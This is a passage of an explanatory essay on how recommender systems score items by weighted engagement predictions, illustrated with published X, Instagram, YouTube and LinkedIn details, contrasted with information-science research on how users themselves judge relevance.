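# Platform relevance and user-defined relevance in recommender systems

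## What does a recommender system do, and what does it mean by "relevant"?

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items for a person from a pool too large to look through. The items may be videos, posts, songs, products or other people's accounts. Social networks, shops, search engines and streaming services all depend on them, and one app often runs several recommender systems. One fills the home page, another picks the next video, and others sort the comments or choose which notifications to send. YouTube reported in *On YouTube's recommendation system* (2021) that its recommendations lead to more viewing than search or channel subscriptions do.

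In 2008 YouTube still ranked videos by popularity. Someone who watched mostly cooking videos would find the latest sports and music clips on the home page, and few people watched them. Most large platforms now rank items separately for each user, and the industry calls the aim of this ranking "relevance". A platform's measure of relevance can be quite different from what a user would mean by the word.

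### One opening of a feed

When a viewer opens YouTube, the system ranks videos for that viewer using their watch history, the time of day and the device they are using, rather than sending each new video out to an audience. Todd Beaupré, who leads growth and discovery at YouTube, described this process in an interview that PPC Land, a marketing news site, covered in September 2026.

A recommender system usually works in three stages, which *E2E-GRec* (2025), a paper on recommendation models, lists as candidate generation, ranking and re-ranking. Before these stages, moderation removes items that break the platform's rules, as Moehring, Cooper and colleagues explain in *Better Feeds* (2025), a guide for platforms and policymakers. Instagram's Explore page, where people go to find something new, is a good example of the three stages because its owner has published the numbers.

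Candidate generation comes first because Instagram holds billions of photos and videos. Meta (2023) writes in an engineering post that it could rank them all if it had infinite computing power and no need for speed. Instead, several "sources" each retrieve a few hundred plausible items, such as posts that are popular locally or similar to ones the user has liked or saved. Meta's *Instagram Explore AI system*, a public description updated in June 2026, gives the total as up to 1,500 items.

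One of these sources uses two neural networks, which are models that learn patterns from examples. One network turns the platform's data about a user into a list of numbers, and the other does the same for each item. Training adjusts both networks until a user's numbers are close to those of the items the user engaged with, for instance by liking them. The system then picks as candidates the items whose numbers are closest to the user's. This is fast because Meta can compute the items' numbers in advance, but it is crude because neither network has data on how this user has dealt with this particular item or its maker, which is usually the most informative data.

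Next, a light ranking model cuts the 1,500 candidates to 100. A heavier model, which does use that more informative data, then estimates how likely the user is to like each remaining item, save it, comment on it or watch it through. A formula weights these estimates and adds them into one score. Meta trained the light model to predict which items the heavy model would rank highest, and the networks that fetch candidates also learned from likes and similar actions. Predicted behaviour therefore determines which items are considered as well as how they are ranked. A post that a user would have been glad to see may well be dropped before the heavy model scores it if similar users rarely tap on it.

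Re-ranking adjusts the finished list. Meta gives the example of a rule against showing consecutive items by the same author, and it may also push down or remove potentially harmful posts. X, formerly Twitter, describes a similar arrangement in the published code of its "For You" feed. It drops posts from blocked accounts and posts with muted words before scoring, lowers the scores of authors who appear repeatedly, and filters out spam and gore at the end. These adjustments also serve the platform's aims. Moehring and colleagues point out that a monotonous feed may hold people's attention today but wear them out over a few months, and *E2E-GRec* lists monetisation among the goals of re-ranking.

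The three stages don't have to be separate programs, and engineers have begun to merge them. Lipkina, Ulianova and colleagues report in *Gryphon-v2* (2026) that a single model replaced a chain of more than 15 candidate generators, a pre-ranker and a final ranker at the streaming service Yandex Music. In a live test, the model raised the number of active users by 1.41%. *UNIQUE* (2026) describes a combined system that has served the home feed and short videos of Baidu's mobile app since February 2026. The Yandex model still proposes candidates and then orders them by a weighted sum of predictions, so the merger changes how the system is built much more than what it optimizes for.

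### Learning taste from other people

Collaborative filtering, the classic way for software to guess what a person will like, uses other people's choices, so the software doesn't need to understand a film or a joke. *GroupLens* (1994) described an early version for netnews, the discussion groups of the early internet, where far more articles appeared than anyone could read. Readers rated articles after reading them, and servers predicted each reader's rating of new ones on the assumption that "people who agreed in the past will probably agree again".

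Suppose Ana and Ben have given the same five articles nearly the same marks, while Carl's marks ran the other way. Ben now gives a sixth article five out of five, and Carl gives it one. To predict Ana's mark, the server gives Ben's mark much more weight than Carl's, and the article goes near the top of Ana's list. YouTube gives the example of a viewer who likes tennis videos and has never watched jazz. If other people who like the same tennis videos also enjoy jazz, the system may recommend jazz to that viewer. The method does not need to represent what jazz is. Meta's list of techniques for fetching Explore's candidates still includes collaborative filtering.

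The score in *GroupLens* predicted the rating a reader would give. Such ratings are explicit feedback, meaning judgements that users give on purpose, by awarding stars or answering a survey. Today's feeds learn mostly from implicit feedback, which is behaviour that the platform records and treats as a sign of preference. LinkedIn's feed model, for example, uses a history of up to 1,000 posts per member and what the member did about each one, including whether the member lingered on it beyond a set time. Collaborative filtering can use either kind of data, but the system predicts the kind of feedback it learns from.

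Platforms have a practical reason to prefer behavioural data to survey answers, because everyone who uses an app produces behavioural data, while few people answer questions. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues describe one advantage of surveys in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024), which came out of a workshop with staff from seven large platforms. A platform can survey a random sample of users, whereas a small and very active minority often produces most of the clicks and comments. Platforms can also use surveys to ask what an action meant. For example, someone who likes a picture of a celebrity at the Grammys may like the awards, the artist or the dress.

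The like button falls between the two kinds of feedback. People press it on purpose, but they may do so out of politeness or because a creator asked them to. A "Not interested" button gives much clearer feedback.

Economists make a related distinction between a revealed preference, which is what a person's behavior suggests they want, and a stated preference, which is what they say they want when asked. Moehring and colleagues class dwell time, clicks and reshares as revealed preferences (their word is "inferred") and survey answers and settings as stated ones. They also class purchases as stated, which most economists would find odd because a purchase is the textbook example of a revealed preference.

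### Two senses of "relevant"

*An Industrial-Scale Sequential Recommender for LinkedIn Feed Ranking* (Hertel, Srivastava et al., 2026) defines "predicted relevance" as the likelihood that a member will click, like, comment, share or take a similar action. X's documentation likewise uses "relevance score" to mean a weighted combination of predicted actions. Platform relevance is the score a platform uses to order items for a user. It usually consists of predicted engagement, which covers any action a user takes on an item and the time spent on it.

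User-defined relevance is the user's own judgement of whether an item is worth seeing, given their interests, aims and situation. No platform can observe it directly. Meta acknowledges this when it calls its scoring formula an "approximation" of the value an item brings to a user.

A woman scrolling before bed might come across a video of two drivers arguing in a car park, watch it to the end and open the comments. The system would log a success and would be working as designed, since one of the things Explore tries to predict is whether a user will watch more than 95% of a video. Other videos of arguments would probably score a little higher for her the next day. But if a friend asked her about the video an hour later, she would say she'd rather not have seen it.

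Often there is no such conflict. A tennis fan who watches twenty minutes of Wimbledon highlights, and closes a stranger's commentary on the match after a few seconds, has very likely shown what he wanted. But Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, wrote in 2018 that posts close to the edge of what Facebook allows draw more engagement "even when they tell us afterwards they don't like the content", a remark that Moehring and colleagues quote. It therefore matters how often people's behaviour differs from their judgement, and whether a platform could rank by their judgement instead.

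### Engagement as a goal, and how platforms test it

Engagement became the industry's standard measure for both ideological and commercial reasons. In *The Politics of Engagement in Platform Governance*, Lewis and Christin (2024) trace the idea at Facebook to three older beliefs that its early leaders combined: that a growing network is a strong one, that media should win their audience's emotional investment (the advertising trade's view), and that participation is the chief democratic virtue. Advertising made the idea profitable, since people who spend more time on a platform see more advertisements.

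YouTube's recommendations used to favour videos that attracted clicks, which rewarded misleading thumbnails. In 2012 the company switched to favouring watch time. It argued that year in *Why We Focus on Watch Time* that more watching was a sign that viewers were happier with what they found, and that it would also bring in more revenue. Fortune (2019) described how such corporate metrics guided most of the company's decisions, including how it paid its staff.

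Unlike clicks and viewing time, which are recorded for individual items, retention measures how many people keep coming back, for example in daily active users or sessions. Many in the industry regard it as the better guide to value, because opening an app is a choice in a way that watching the next clip may not be. Beaupré said YouTube aims for long-term value to the user, which the company gauges partly by whether people return. The Yandex result was a gain in active users, whereas Hertel and colleagues reported their new LinkedIn model's success as 2.10% more time spent and 3.52% more likes, comments and reshares.

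The claim that platforms "maximise engagement" is imprecise. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish between the predictions in the ranking formula, the metrics used to decide whether to launch a new feature, a team's goals for the half-year or year, and company-wide targets such as daily users or revenue. A platform can rank by predicted clicks and comments because it has found that doing so brings people back.

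A platform needs a comparison over time to learn whether a version of its recommender has a lasting effect on users' behaviour. The usual test before a launch gives a new version to only some users and runs for a week or two. A holdout experiment keeps a randomly chosen group on a different version for much longer, often for months and sometimes for years. Because the group is chosen at random, a lasting difference in behaviour between it and everyone else must come from the version.

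The length of a test matters because a change can raise activity at first and lower it later. Facebook once gave a random group of users a ranking formula with fewer of its quality terms, which demote content such as clickbait. Cunningham and colleagues report that after a month these users were more active by most measures and saw about 0.4% more posts. After two years they were less active than other users, although a two-week test would have favoured the change.

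Platforms have used the same method to compare ranked feeds with chronological ones, which show the newest posts first. In 2016, Twitter began a long-running holdout in which a group of users had a chronological feed, and they saw about 38% fewer posts a day than other users. In a 2020 experiment, a mostly chronological feed cut time spent by an average of 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram over three months. Cunningham and colleagues take such results as strong evidence that ranking by predicted engagement raises use and retention.

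They also note that the ranked feeds in these comparisons included much besides engagement predictions, that the chronological feeds usually kept some quality filters, and that the experiments measured effects only on viewers, not on the people who make the posts. A fall in use is also hard to interpret. People may have left the chronological feed sooner because it was worse or because it was easier to put down, and the number of posts seen would fall in both cases.

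## How does a platform turn clicks and watch time into a relevance score?

The ranking stage leaves a platform with several predictions about every post, such as the chance that the user will like it and the chance that they will reply. A feed has only one order, so the platform has to turn these predictions into a single number. It does this with a value model, a formula that multiplies each predicted probability by a weight and adds up the results:

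score(user, item) = Σ weight(action) × P(action)

P(action) is the probability, between 0 and 1, that this user will take the action on this item, and Σ means adding the products for all the actions.

Suppose a platform predicts only likes and replies, and scores a post by multiplying each probability by a weight and adding the results. A user has a 0.10 chance of liking post A and a 0.01 chance of replying to it. For post B, the chances are 0.04 and 0.03. With both weights at 1, A scores 0.11 and B scores 0.07, so A ranks first. If the platform raises the weight on replies to 10, A scores 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.20 and B scores 0.04 + 0.30 = 0.34, so B ranks first. B overtakes A once a reply counts for more than three likes.

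The user and the posts are the same in both cases, and the predictions may be perfectly accurate. Engineers can check a prediction against what users later do, but they can't use data on likes and replies to determine how many likes a reply is worth. Someone at the platform has to decide that, and the decision determines which post counts as more relevant. Only the ratios between the weights affect the order, so doubling every weight would double every score and leave the feed unchanged.

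### Where the probabilities come from

The platform trains a model on its logs to estimate the probabilities. Whenever the app shows someone a post, it records what they do next. Each showing becomes a training example, which pairs the data the platform had about the user and the post at the time with a 1 for every action the user took and a 0 for every action they didn't. Training adjusts the model to reduce the difference between its estimates and these ones and zeros. If training goes well, about one in ten posts with a predicted 0.10 chance of a like will get one.

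According to *Ranking by Engagement* (Cunningham, 2023), predictions of whether a user will engage with an item often rely mostly on two simple numbers: how often the user has engaged with similar items, such as those by the same author, and how often other people have engaged with the item. Neural networks help most when there is little engagement history.

X now relies almost entirely on a neural network to score posts. X writes that it has removed "every single hand-engineered feature" and that the model works from the history of what the user liked, replied to and shared. The network makes about sixty predictions for each post, according to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an unsigned blog post based on an AI-assisted reading of the code. One is how many seconds the user will spend looking at the post.

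The network scores each post without access to the other candidates. A post's score therefore doesn't depend on the other posts in its batch, and X can store scores and reuse them for up to three minutes. But ten posts about the same goal in the same match can all score highly, even though few people would want to read the tenth, so X has to thin them out afterwards.

### The weights Twitter and X have published

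On March 31, 2023, Twitter became the first major social media platform to release much of its recommendation code and publish its formula alongside it. Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan explained in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm* why he considered the formula the most important part of the release. The code didn't include the weights because Twitter adjusted them too often to keep them there.

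*What Can We Learn from Twitter's Open Source Algorithm*, from CSMaP, a research centre at New York University, gives the original weights relative to a retweet, which counts as 1. A like counted as 0.5, a reply as 27, and a reply that the tweet's author responded to as 75. Twitter soon revised the file containing these weights, which may explain why *How Twitter's Algorithm Really Works*, another reading of the code, gives 13.5 for a reply, exactly half the original figure. The newsletter *X Just Open Sourced Its Algorithm* puts the old weight for reporting a tweet at roughly −369.

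Twitter also multiplied the scores of tweets from paying subscribers by two to four, a boost unrelated to the reader's interests. Narayanan warned that this does not mean two to four times as many readers, because the effect on reach depends on the tweet and on how each user responds to it.

The company, by then called X, later rebuilt the system. VentureBeat's *X open sources its algorithm* (2026) noted that a release in January 2026 left out the numerical weights. On August 13 X published the weights it was using, as Antipov reported for a Russian technology site in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (2026). X has changed some of them since. The December figures below come from *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a thread by Mick, a user who goes through each release with the help of an AI model.

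| Predicted action | Weight in August 2026 | Weight in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Liking the post | 0.5 | 0.708 |
| Clicking on the post | 0.4 | 0.274 |
| Following the author | 4 | 4 |
| Sending the post by direct message | 5 | 5 |
| Copying the link | 20 | 20 |
| Replying, if user and author follow each other | 20 | 20 |
| Choosing "not interested" | −43.2 | −55.72 |
| Blocking the author | −31.2 | −31.2 |
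| Muting the author | −58.8 | −58.8 |
| Reporting the post | −234 | −234 |

In August an ordinary reply had a weight of 5, as did a quote, and a repost had a weight of 1.

Each weight multiplies the predicted probability that one viewer will take an action, such as liking or reporting a post. The formula doesn't count the likes or reports the post has already received, so a single report doesn't cancel 468 likes. In August, many people divided one weight by the other and concluded that it did, and X added a correction to the code the next day. According to X's note, a report is on average more than a thousand times less likely than a like. If it were exactly a thousand times less likely, the report term would subtract 0.234 for every 0.5 that the like term added. The report weight is the largest in the table and the like weight is one of the smallest, but on an average post the report weight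 has less than half the effect.

X's weights thus reflect both how much the company cares about an action and how rare the action is, since the probability of a rare action would otherwise add almost nothing to the sum. An outsider who has only the weights can't separate the two. Copying a link may have a weight of 20 because X considers it a strong sign of value, because people seldom do it, or both.

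Changes in the ratios are easier to interpret. Mick records the penalty for "not interested" rising in four steps between August and December. But X raised the weight on likes by a larger proportion over the same period, so the penalty fell from about 86 times the weight of a like to about 79 times. The penalty rose relative to actions whose weights stayed the same, such as copying a link.

A tiny weight can matter a lot if it multiplies a large quantity. In 2023 Narayanan was glad that Twitter's formula apparently had no term for dwell time, the time someone pauses on a post, because people slow down to look at trashy posts that they would never choose to share. X's 2026 formula does have one, with a weight of 0.004 per second. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* points out that it would take 125 seconds to match a certain like, but likes are far from certain. Ten predicted seconds would add 0.04 to the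 score, more than the 0.025 added by a 5% chance of a like. This assumes that the formula uses the model's estimate in plain seconds, and the blog cautions that any rescaling would change the comparison.

### Changing what a reply is worth

X recently changed the weight it gives to predicted replies. People reply to posts that make them angry, so a formula that rewards likely replies also rewards provocation. In a post reported in 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds*, Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, called the reply prediction the largest contributor to users seeing "ragebait" and said that X had responded by giving the prediction a "15x boost" for posts by friends.

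In the code, the change adds 15 to the usual reply weight of 5, making it 20. It applies only to original posts, and only when the user and the author follow each other. Suppose a user has a 0.03 chance of replying to a stranger's insult and the same chance of replying to a friend's question about where to eat. The possible reply adds 0.15 to the score of the stranger's post and 0.60 to the friend's, because X has decided that a reply to a friend is worth more.

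In November, X added labels for posts that fish for replies, clicks or shares. X says that when it ranks a post with the reply label, "Predicted replies are not counted." Mick found that the latest release looks up these labels when it builds a feed, but couldn't confirm that the penalty was active because one switch isn't in the public code.

X then adjusts the weighted sum. It multiplies the scores of posts from accounts the user doesn't follow by 0.75, so these posts need a score a third higher to tie with posts from accounts the user follows. The second post by the same author keeps 62.5% of its score and the third about 44%, with a floor of 25%. X can also lift one new post by a little-known author to around fifteenth place, and it may rearrange the finished list so that advertisements appear next to suitable posts.

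### From clicks to watch time

Video platforms can rank videos by how long they predict someone will watch, which often gives a different order from ranking by predicted clicks. For example, 10% of viewers might open a video with a lurid thumbnail and watch for an average of one minute, while 5% might open a plainer video and watch for an average of six. Ranking by clicks would put the lurid video first. Expected watch time is the chance of a click multiplied by the average minutes watched after it, so the plainer video would rank first on that measure, with 0.3 minutes to the lurid video's 0.1.

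In 2012, YouTube switched to a combination of clicks and watch time. The company later reported that clicks fell at first but retention rose in the long run. Cunningham and colleagues cite this as evidence that some kinds of engagement are better signs of value than others, but they give no figure for either effect, and the evidence is YouTube's account of its own decision.

*Evaluating Sequential Recommendations in the Wild*, by Klimashevskaia, Alvsvåg and colleagues, does give figures from a more recent field test, which compared two models at TV 2, a Norwegian broadcaster, in May 2024. When a film or series ended, the streaming service suggested three titles to watch next. One model chose them based on the viewer's long-term tastes, and the other also factored in what people tend to watch after the title that had just finished.

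People clicked on the long-term model's suggestions slightly more often, 1.73% of the times they appeared, compared with 1.65% for the other model. But only 24.2% of those who clicked watched at least half of the film or episode, compared with 26.7% for the other model. The researchers think the long-term model made people curious about titles that turned out to suit them less well.

The paper describes the second model's gain in viewing as substantial, at about 10%. The gain per suggestion shown is smaller, because that model also got fewer clicks. For every 10,000 times suggestions appeared, the second model led to about 44 half-watched titles and the long-term model to about 42. A team that judged the models by clicks alone would still have picked the one that led to less viewing.

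Testing on old logs would also have misled such a team. Before the live test, the researchers checked how well each model predicted what people in the logs had watched next. On a scale where 1 means that the top suggestion was always correct, the long-term model scored 0.003 and the other model scored 0.147. Yet the long-term model did better on clicks with real viewers. Logs record what people did with the choices they had at the time, so they are an imperfect guide to what the same people will do with new choices.

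Watch time is biased toward long videos. Five minutes of a dull hour-long video count for more than all of an excellent two-minute one. A platform can correct for this by predicting the share of a video that someone will watch, as Instagram does in part. It must then decide how much weight to give that share compared with a minute of watch time, a like or a comment.

### How platforms choose the weights

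In principle, a platform could use data to find the weights that bring the most people back to the app over the following year, instead of guessing how many likes a reply should count for. Cunningham and colleagues report that platforms often want to do this, but that there is no agreed method. Companies can test only a few combinations of weights because each needs its own large, long-running experiment. Past data from ordinary use is plentiful, but it mixes up the effect of the posts with differences between the people who saw them. For example, someone who writes a lot of comments may return every day because they are a devoted user, whatever the platform shows them.

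Platform staff therefore work partly from rules of thumb. At the workshop behind the paper, they said that the actions most closely tied to long-term use tend to take time, effort or intent. A long comment is a better sign than a short one, and a repost with added text is better than a bare repost. They also included bookmarking, but by Mick's reading X currently gives bookmarks no weight, so platforms haven't settled on a single list.

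If a platform chooses its weights to increase retention, someone must still decide, at a higher level, that retention is the right goal. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish four levels of objective, and the value model is the lowest. The second is the launch test, and the third is the team's longer-term goals, which the team checks against a holdout group that has received none of its new features. The highest level is company-wide figures, which can include the share of views that go to rule-breaking posts.

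A change can reduce viewing at first and increase it later. Cunningham and colleagues report that when YouTube demoted trashy and tabloid-like videos, people were watching 0.5% less after three weeks. A team that judged launches by watch time would have had grounds to drop the change. By three months, viewing had recovered and was higher than in the holdout group. A company willing to wait for that increase could therefore demote tabloid videos solely to increase viewing.

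Critics who say that a platform maximises engagement are usually right about its value model, but they may be wrong about what its executives want. Cunningham argues that leaders care most about long-run retention and would give up a good deal of engagement to get it. One piece of evidence is that listed companies usually report their number of active users to investors, and Cunningham knew of none that reported total engagement. Yet individual teams often have targets for short-term engagement, mainly because it is easier to measure. Executives' intentions do little for users if the people who adjust the ranking every week are working towards those targets instead.

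### Why the formula is mostly engagement

Executives who want people to return accept a formula made of likes and clicks because people use feeds ranked this way more than chronological ones. Use fell by a large amount in the Twitter holdout and in the 2020 tests at Facebook and Instagram. A 2018 Facebook test suggests that such losses build up gradually. After 10 days on a mostly chronological feed, time spent was down by only 3%, but Cunningham notes that it was still falling steadily when Facebook's analysts wrote up the result. Facebook's weighted count of "meaningful social interactions", such as comments and reshares, had dropped by about 20%.

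The public evidence for ranking's effect on use is stronger than the evidence for its effect on retention. The published results of the two Facebook experiments don't include the effect on daily users, and the Twitter result is about the number of posts seen. For retention, Cunningham says that ranked feeds typically raise daily users by 1% to 9%, and the platform staff at the workshop also reported lasting effects. They are in a position to know, but outsiders can't check most of the experiments they have in mind.

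Because these tests compare whole systems, part of the gap could come from terms unrelated to likes or clicks. Authors also complicate the comparison, because users in the chronological group still see posts written for an audience with ranked feeds. If everyone switched to chronological feeds, authors would adapt, perhaps by posting more often to stay near the top. Cunningham expects that the gap in retention would be wider if experiments captured such network effects, which is plausible but hard to test. An experiment with nearly 5,000 X users, summarised in Nature Asia's *Social sciences* (2026), suggests that the ranked feed may also shift political opinions.

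Platforms have reasons besides the experiments to rank by predicted engagement. Predicting engagement is a well-defined problem, and engineers can tell within days whether a new model does it better. Judging the quality of a post is much more open-ended. Cunningham adds that many engineers regard judging quality as paternalistic, because they think people's actions show what they want, and that companies are wary of seeming to take sides in political disputes. In 2020 Facebook told engineers working on its feed to avoid words such as "trust" and "quality" and to talk about user preferences instead.

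### The reply from Instagram's staff

Some people who work on these systems object to this whole description. Arcamona, Bartolo and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Tradeoffs in Ranking and Recommendation Algorithms*, argue that "focusing solely on engagement does not capture the complexity of these systems." Three of the four authors worked at Meta, which owns Instagram, and the fourth was a doctoral student. The article appeared in Lawfare, which receives money from Meta, but it went through the usual submission process and nobody paid for it.

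Instagram's stated goal is "user value", not the longest possible time on the platform. Its engagement data suggests that people want more clickbait, but in surveys they often say they didn't find it worthwhile, so Instagram uses predicted survey answers alongside engagement. It also refuses to recommend certain kinds of posts, such as sensationalist or misleading ones, however many likes they would attract. Ranking also varies across the app: Stories favours close friends, while popularity matters more on Explore.

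Much of this is true and consistent with what Cunningham describes. A company that wants people to come back next year has good reason to demote clickbait today. Arcamona and colleagues make this argument, writing that Instagram depends on users having positive experiences and on advertisers being willing to appear there. They also concede that relying too heavily on engagement can entrench popular creators, favour short-term interests and encourage sensationalism.

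They are less convincing when they list the many signals that recommender systems use besides engagement, such as how recent a post is and what it is about. A system can use a post's age or topic as an input and still be predicting clicks. For example, a model that learns that a user tends to like recent posts about football is still optimising for likes. Their claim that ranking by content doesn't prioritise engagement is also less convincing, because the platform usually works out which topics interest someone from what that person has watched and liked.

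If the platform predicts a user's survey answer and gives that prediction its own weight, the score includes an estimate of what the user would say about the post. How much this estimate affects the score depends on its weight. Arcamona and colleagues don't publish Instagram's weights, so readers can't tell whether a video the user would probably call a waste of time still ranks highly because the user would probably also send it to a friend.

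## Why does relevance depend on who is judging, and when?

A platform that predicts what a user would say about a post has to assume that the user has a fairly definite opinion. Information scientists, who study how people find and use documents, have argued about that assumption since the 1950s. Long before feeds existed, their work on library indexes and search engines showed them that what a system retrieves as relevant can differ from what a person considers relevant.

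### From matching a topic to serving a person

In early retrieval systems, an indexer gave each document subject terms, and the system returned the documents whose terms matched a searcher's request. In *Subject Analysis for Information Retrieval*, a paper for a 1958 international conference, Vickery showed why a match might not establish relevance. A good index can separate the destruction of bacteria by dyestuffs from the destruction of dyestuffs by bacteria, yet someone who asks for one may be glad to get the other. Vickery concluded that "user relevance" should determine how finely an index divides its subjects, and that designers could discover user relevance only by studying how people used the system.

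Vickery travelled to that conference with Cyril Cleverdon, according to ISKO, a society for the study of knowledge organisation. Cleverdon later ran the Cranfield tests, which compared retrieval systems on a fixed set of documents and questions, using human judgements of which documents answered which question. TREC, a long-running series of search evaluations in the United States, still uses this design. Saracevic (2007), in a two-part review of research on relevance, lists five assumptions behind it: only the topic counts, a document is either relevant or not, people judge each document independently of the others, their judgements don't change, and different judges agree. Saracevic thinks all five are easy to challenge, but grants that engineers who relied on them built much better search systems.

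Patrick Wilson pointed out in 1968 that a document on exactly the right topic may not interest someone who already knows what is in it. Two large studies published in 1967 had each found about 40 variables that affected people's judgements, such as the difficulty of the text and the judge's own knowledge. *Relevance* (Mizzaro, 1997), a history covering about 160 papers, also records a concern about taking the individual user into account. Robert Fairthorne argued in 1963 that doing so makes any text relevant to any request from some point of view.

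In 1990 Linda Schamber, Michael Eisenberg and Michael Nilan agreed that relevance shifts with the person and the situation, but argued that people judge it systematically, so researchers can study it. Saracevic calls the claim that relevance depends on the situation close to a truism, and complains that the three never properly explained what a situation was. But their paper prompted researchers to ask people what they look for. Schamber interviewed 30 users of weather information, who mentioned criteria such as accuracy, how recent a forecast was and whether it covered the right place. She and Carol Barry then compared those answers with those of academics searching for literature, and found ten criteria in common. This overlap makes Fairthorne's worry look weaker. People seem to apply similar criteria but reach different judgments because their circumstances differ.

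Mizzaro tried to put the many proposed kinds of relevance into one scheme. The scheme defines each kind by what the person is judging (a whole document, a summary of it or the information it conveys), what they are judging it against (a typed query, a need or the underlying problem), which aspects count (topic, task or wider context), and when they judge it. Saracevic (2007) puts the core idea more simply, saying that "relevant" always implies "to" something. Relevance is a relation between an item and a context, based on some property such as usefulness, and it can be stronger or weaker. A search engine has a query to represent the context, but a feed usually has only a record of past behaviour and a few facts such as the time of day.

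In 1984, David Ellis described a drawback of the richer definition as a paradox: the closer researchers come to "real" relevance, the less they can measure it. Engineers can check a topic match or a predicted click at scale, but not whether an article solved someone's problem.

### One video, one cyclist

Suppose a platform is deciding whether to show a video on mending a punctured bicycle tyre to a woman who cycles every day. The video is topically relevant because she is interested in bicycles, but she has mended dozens of tyres and would learn nothing from it. Then she agrees to teach a repair class for children on Saturday and needs a clear demonstration to show them. The video is now highly relevant to her task, and stays so until the class is over, although neither the video nor her knowledge has changed.

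Saracevic calls these topical, cognitive and situational relevance. Some theorists nest them. Dagobert Soergel, for example, held that a useful item must be on topic, suitable for the user and new to them. The cyclist's video would fail that test even on Friday evening, which suggests that the nesting is too strict. Stephen Harter went further in 1992, arguing that being on topic is neither necessary nor sufficient for relevance, because people often get an idea they need from a text about something else.

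People's purposes also change which criteria matter. In a study that Saracevic summarises, Xu asked 113 students to search the web for self-education or relaxation and then evaluate two documents each. They valued novelty and reliability as well as the topic when they wanted to learn, but the topic and how easy the document was to understand when they wanted enjoyment. Novelty made no significant difference to the students' evaluations when they were searching for enjoyment. A platform that always penalised familiar material would therefore serve the same person well on some visits and badly on others.

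### How much two judges disagree

The first known attempt to compare two retrieval systems by relevance failed because the groups involved could not agree on which documents were relevant. In a study from 1956, two groups searched the same 15,000 documents for answers to 98 requests, and each judged what it had found. They disagreed so much that they met to reconcile their lists, but Saracevic reports that their rate of agreement afterwards was still only 30.9%.

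In *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Measurement of Retrieval Effectiveness*, Ellen Voorhees later used judgements from professional assessors at TREC to test whether disagreement between assessors makes comparisons between search systems unreliable. According to NIST, the American standards institute that runs TREC, each topic had a primary assessor and two secondary ones, drawn from a group of 14. The usual measure of agreement is overlap, which is the number of documents that both assessors call relevant divided by the number that at least one of them does. If two assessors each mark 100 documents as relevant and 53 of these are the same, the overlap is 53 ÷ 147, or 0.36.

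Parry, Fröbe and colleagues (2025) give the same figure for Voorhees's study in *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections*. In that study, trained people judged news articles against a written description of what the searcher wanted. When Parry and colleagues repeated the exercise with eight academics, short passages and queries of about eight words with no description, the overlap fell to 0.15. They also used four grades of relevance instead of Voorhees's two, so the missing descriptions may explain only part of the fall. Still, judges have to guess more when they know less about what someone wants, and a feed often has no query at all.

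Voorhees nevertheless found that search systems ranked in nearly the same order whichever assessor's judgements she used. The rankings had a correlation of 0.89, where 1 means an identical order. Ignoring ties, about 95 of every 100 pairs of systems kept the same order. Parry and colleagues got almost the same result, though some of the newer systems dropped noticeably under the new judgements.

Quirks of individual judges largely cancel out over many topics. A platform can likewise learn from a large test that one ranking pleases users more than another, yet still have little idea whether a particular video will please a particular person.

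Disagreement also limits accuracy when one person's judgements serve as the right answers for everybody. Parry and colleagues scored their human assessors' choices against the official ones, as if the assessors were search engines. They put the sensible upper limit at about 0.81, where 1 is a perfect ranking, and the best systems already score between 0.78 and 0.80. A system that scored well above the limit would probably have learned how the official assessor reads the queries, which would not necessarily make it more useful to searchers.

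### How much people disagree with themselves

A recommender that learns each user's taste can avoid the limit set by disagreement between people, because it doesn't have to satisfy a stranger's judgement. It is still limited by changes in the user's own judgement, since NIST notes that relevance judgements also vary "for same assessor over time".

Some of this variation is reasonable. Saracevic describes a study of 22 graduate students who judged documents at the start and end of a semester-long project. Of the documents they had considered relevant at first, they still considered 82% relevant at the end, but they cited only 12%. In another study, 11 students preparing research proposals judged that 23% of the references they found were relevant at the beginning of term and 11% in the middle. Their criteria hardly changed in that time, but they had learned more about what they needed.

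People's judgements of relevance also depend on the order in which they see things. In experiments in the 1980s, people gave the same documents different scores depending on whether the best or the worst came first. Mizzaro cites a later experiment in which the effect didn't appear with fewer than 15 documents but seemed to appear with more. People scroll past 15 posts in a minute or two, so a ranking can affect the judgements its designers want to predict.

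Film ratings give a cleaner measure of inconsistency, because a film doesn't change and the viewer usually has no task that it must serve. Hill and colleagues, in *Recommending and Evaluating Choices in a Virtual Community of Use* (1995), had people rate films again after six weeks, and the two sets of ratings had a correlation of 0.83. Amatriain, Pujol and Oliver, in *I Like It... I Like It Not* (2009), had people rate the same films on three occasions. On a five-star scale, the typical difference between two occasions was between 0.56 and 0.82 stars, depending on how they made the comparison. (This is a root mean square, which gives large differences extra weight.)

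Why this limits a recommender is easiest to see if each rating consists of two parts:

rating = lasting taste + passing error

The passing error might come from the viewer's mood, the last film they rated or a slip of memory. If the errors on two occasions are unrelated and equally large, the difference between the two ratings is on average √2 times as large as one error, because it contains both. Dividing 0.56 and 0.82 by √2 gives about 0.4 and 0.6 stars, so a recommender that knew everyone's lasting taste perfectly would still miss their next rating by about that much. By the same reasoning, Hill's 0.83 means that the correlation between any prediction of taste and an actual rating can be at most √0.83, or about 0.91.

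These limits hold only if the error is unpredictable. If people rate comedies lower on Monday mornings, a system that accounts for the day can predict their ratings better than one that assumes fixed tastes. Some of what looks like noise may be the effect of situation that Schamber, Eisenberg and Nilan described.

The calculation also treats stars as equal steps, although someone may feel that the gap between four and five stars is much wider than between two and three. In *We're Still Doing It (All) Wrong*, Said, Pera and Ekstrand criticise recommender research for this mistake with ratings, and for treating behaviour as truth and preferences as stable. Using clicks instead of stars doesn't remove the problem, because someone who skips a video today might well have watched it yesterday.

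### Which judgement is the user's own?

Even a consistent person can hold several opinions about the same item. A man with an exam next week opens an app and comes across a hidden-camera prank in which someone frightens a shop assistant. He wants to watch it. Afterwards he is glad he did, because it was the funniest thing he had seen all week. But he had meant to study that evening and would have preferred an app that helped him do so. He also thinks it is wrong to humiliate people at work for an audience, and wishes nobody would promote such videos.

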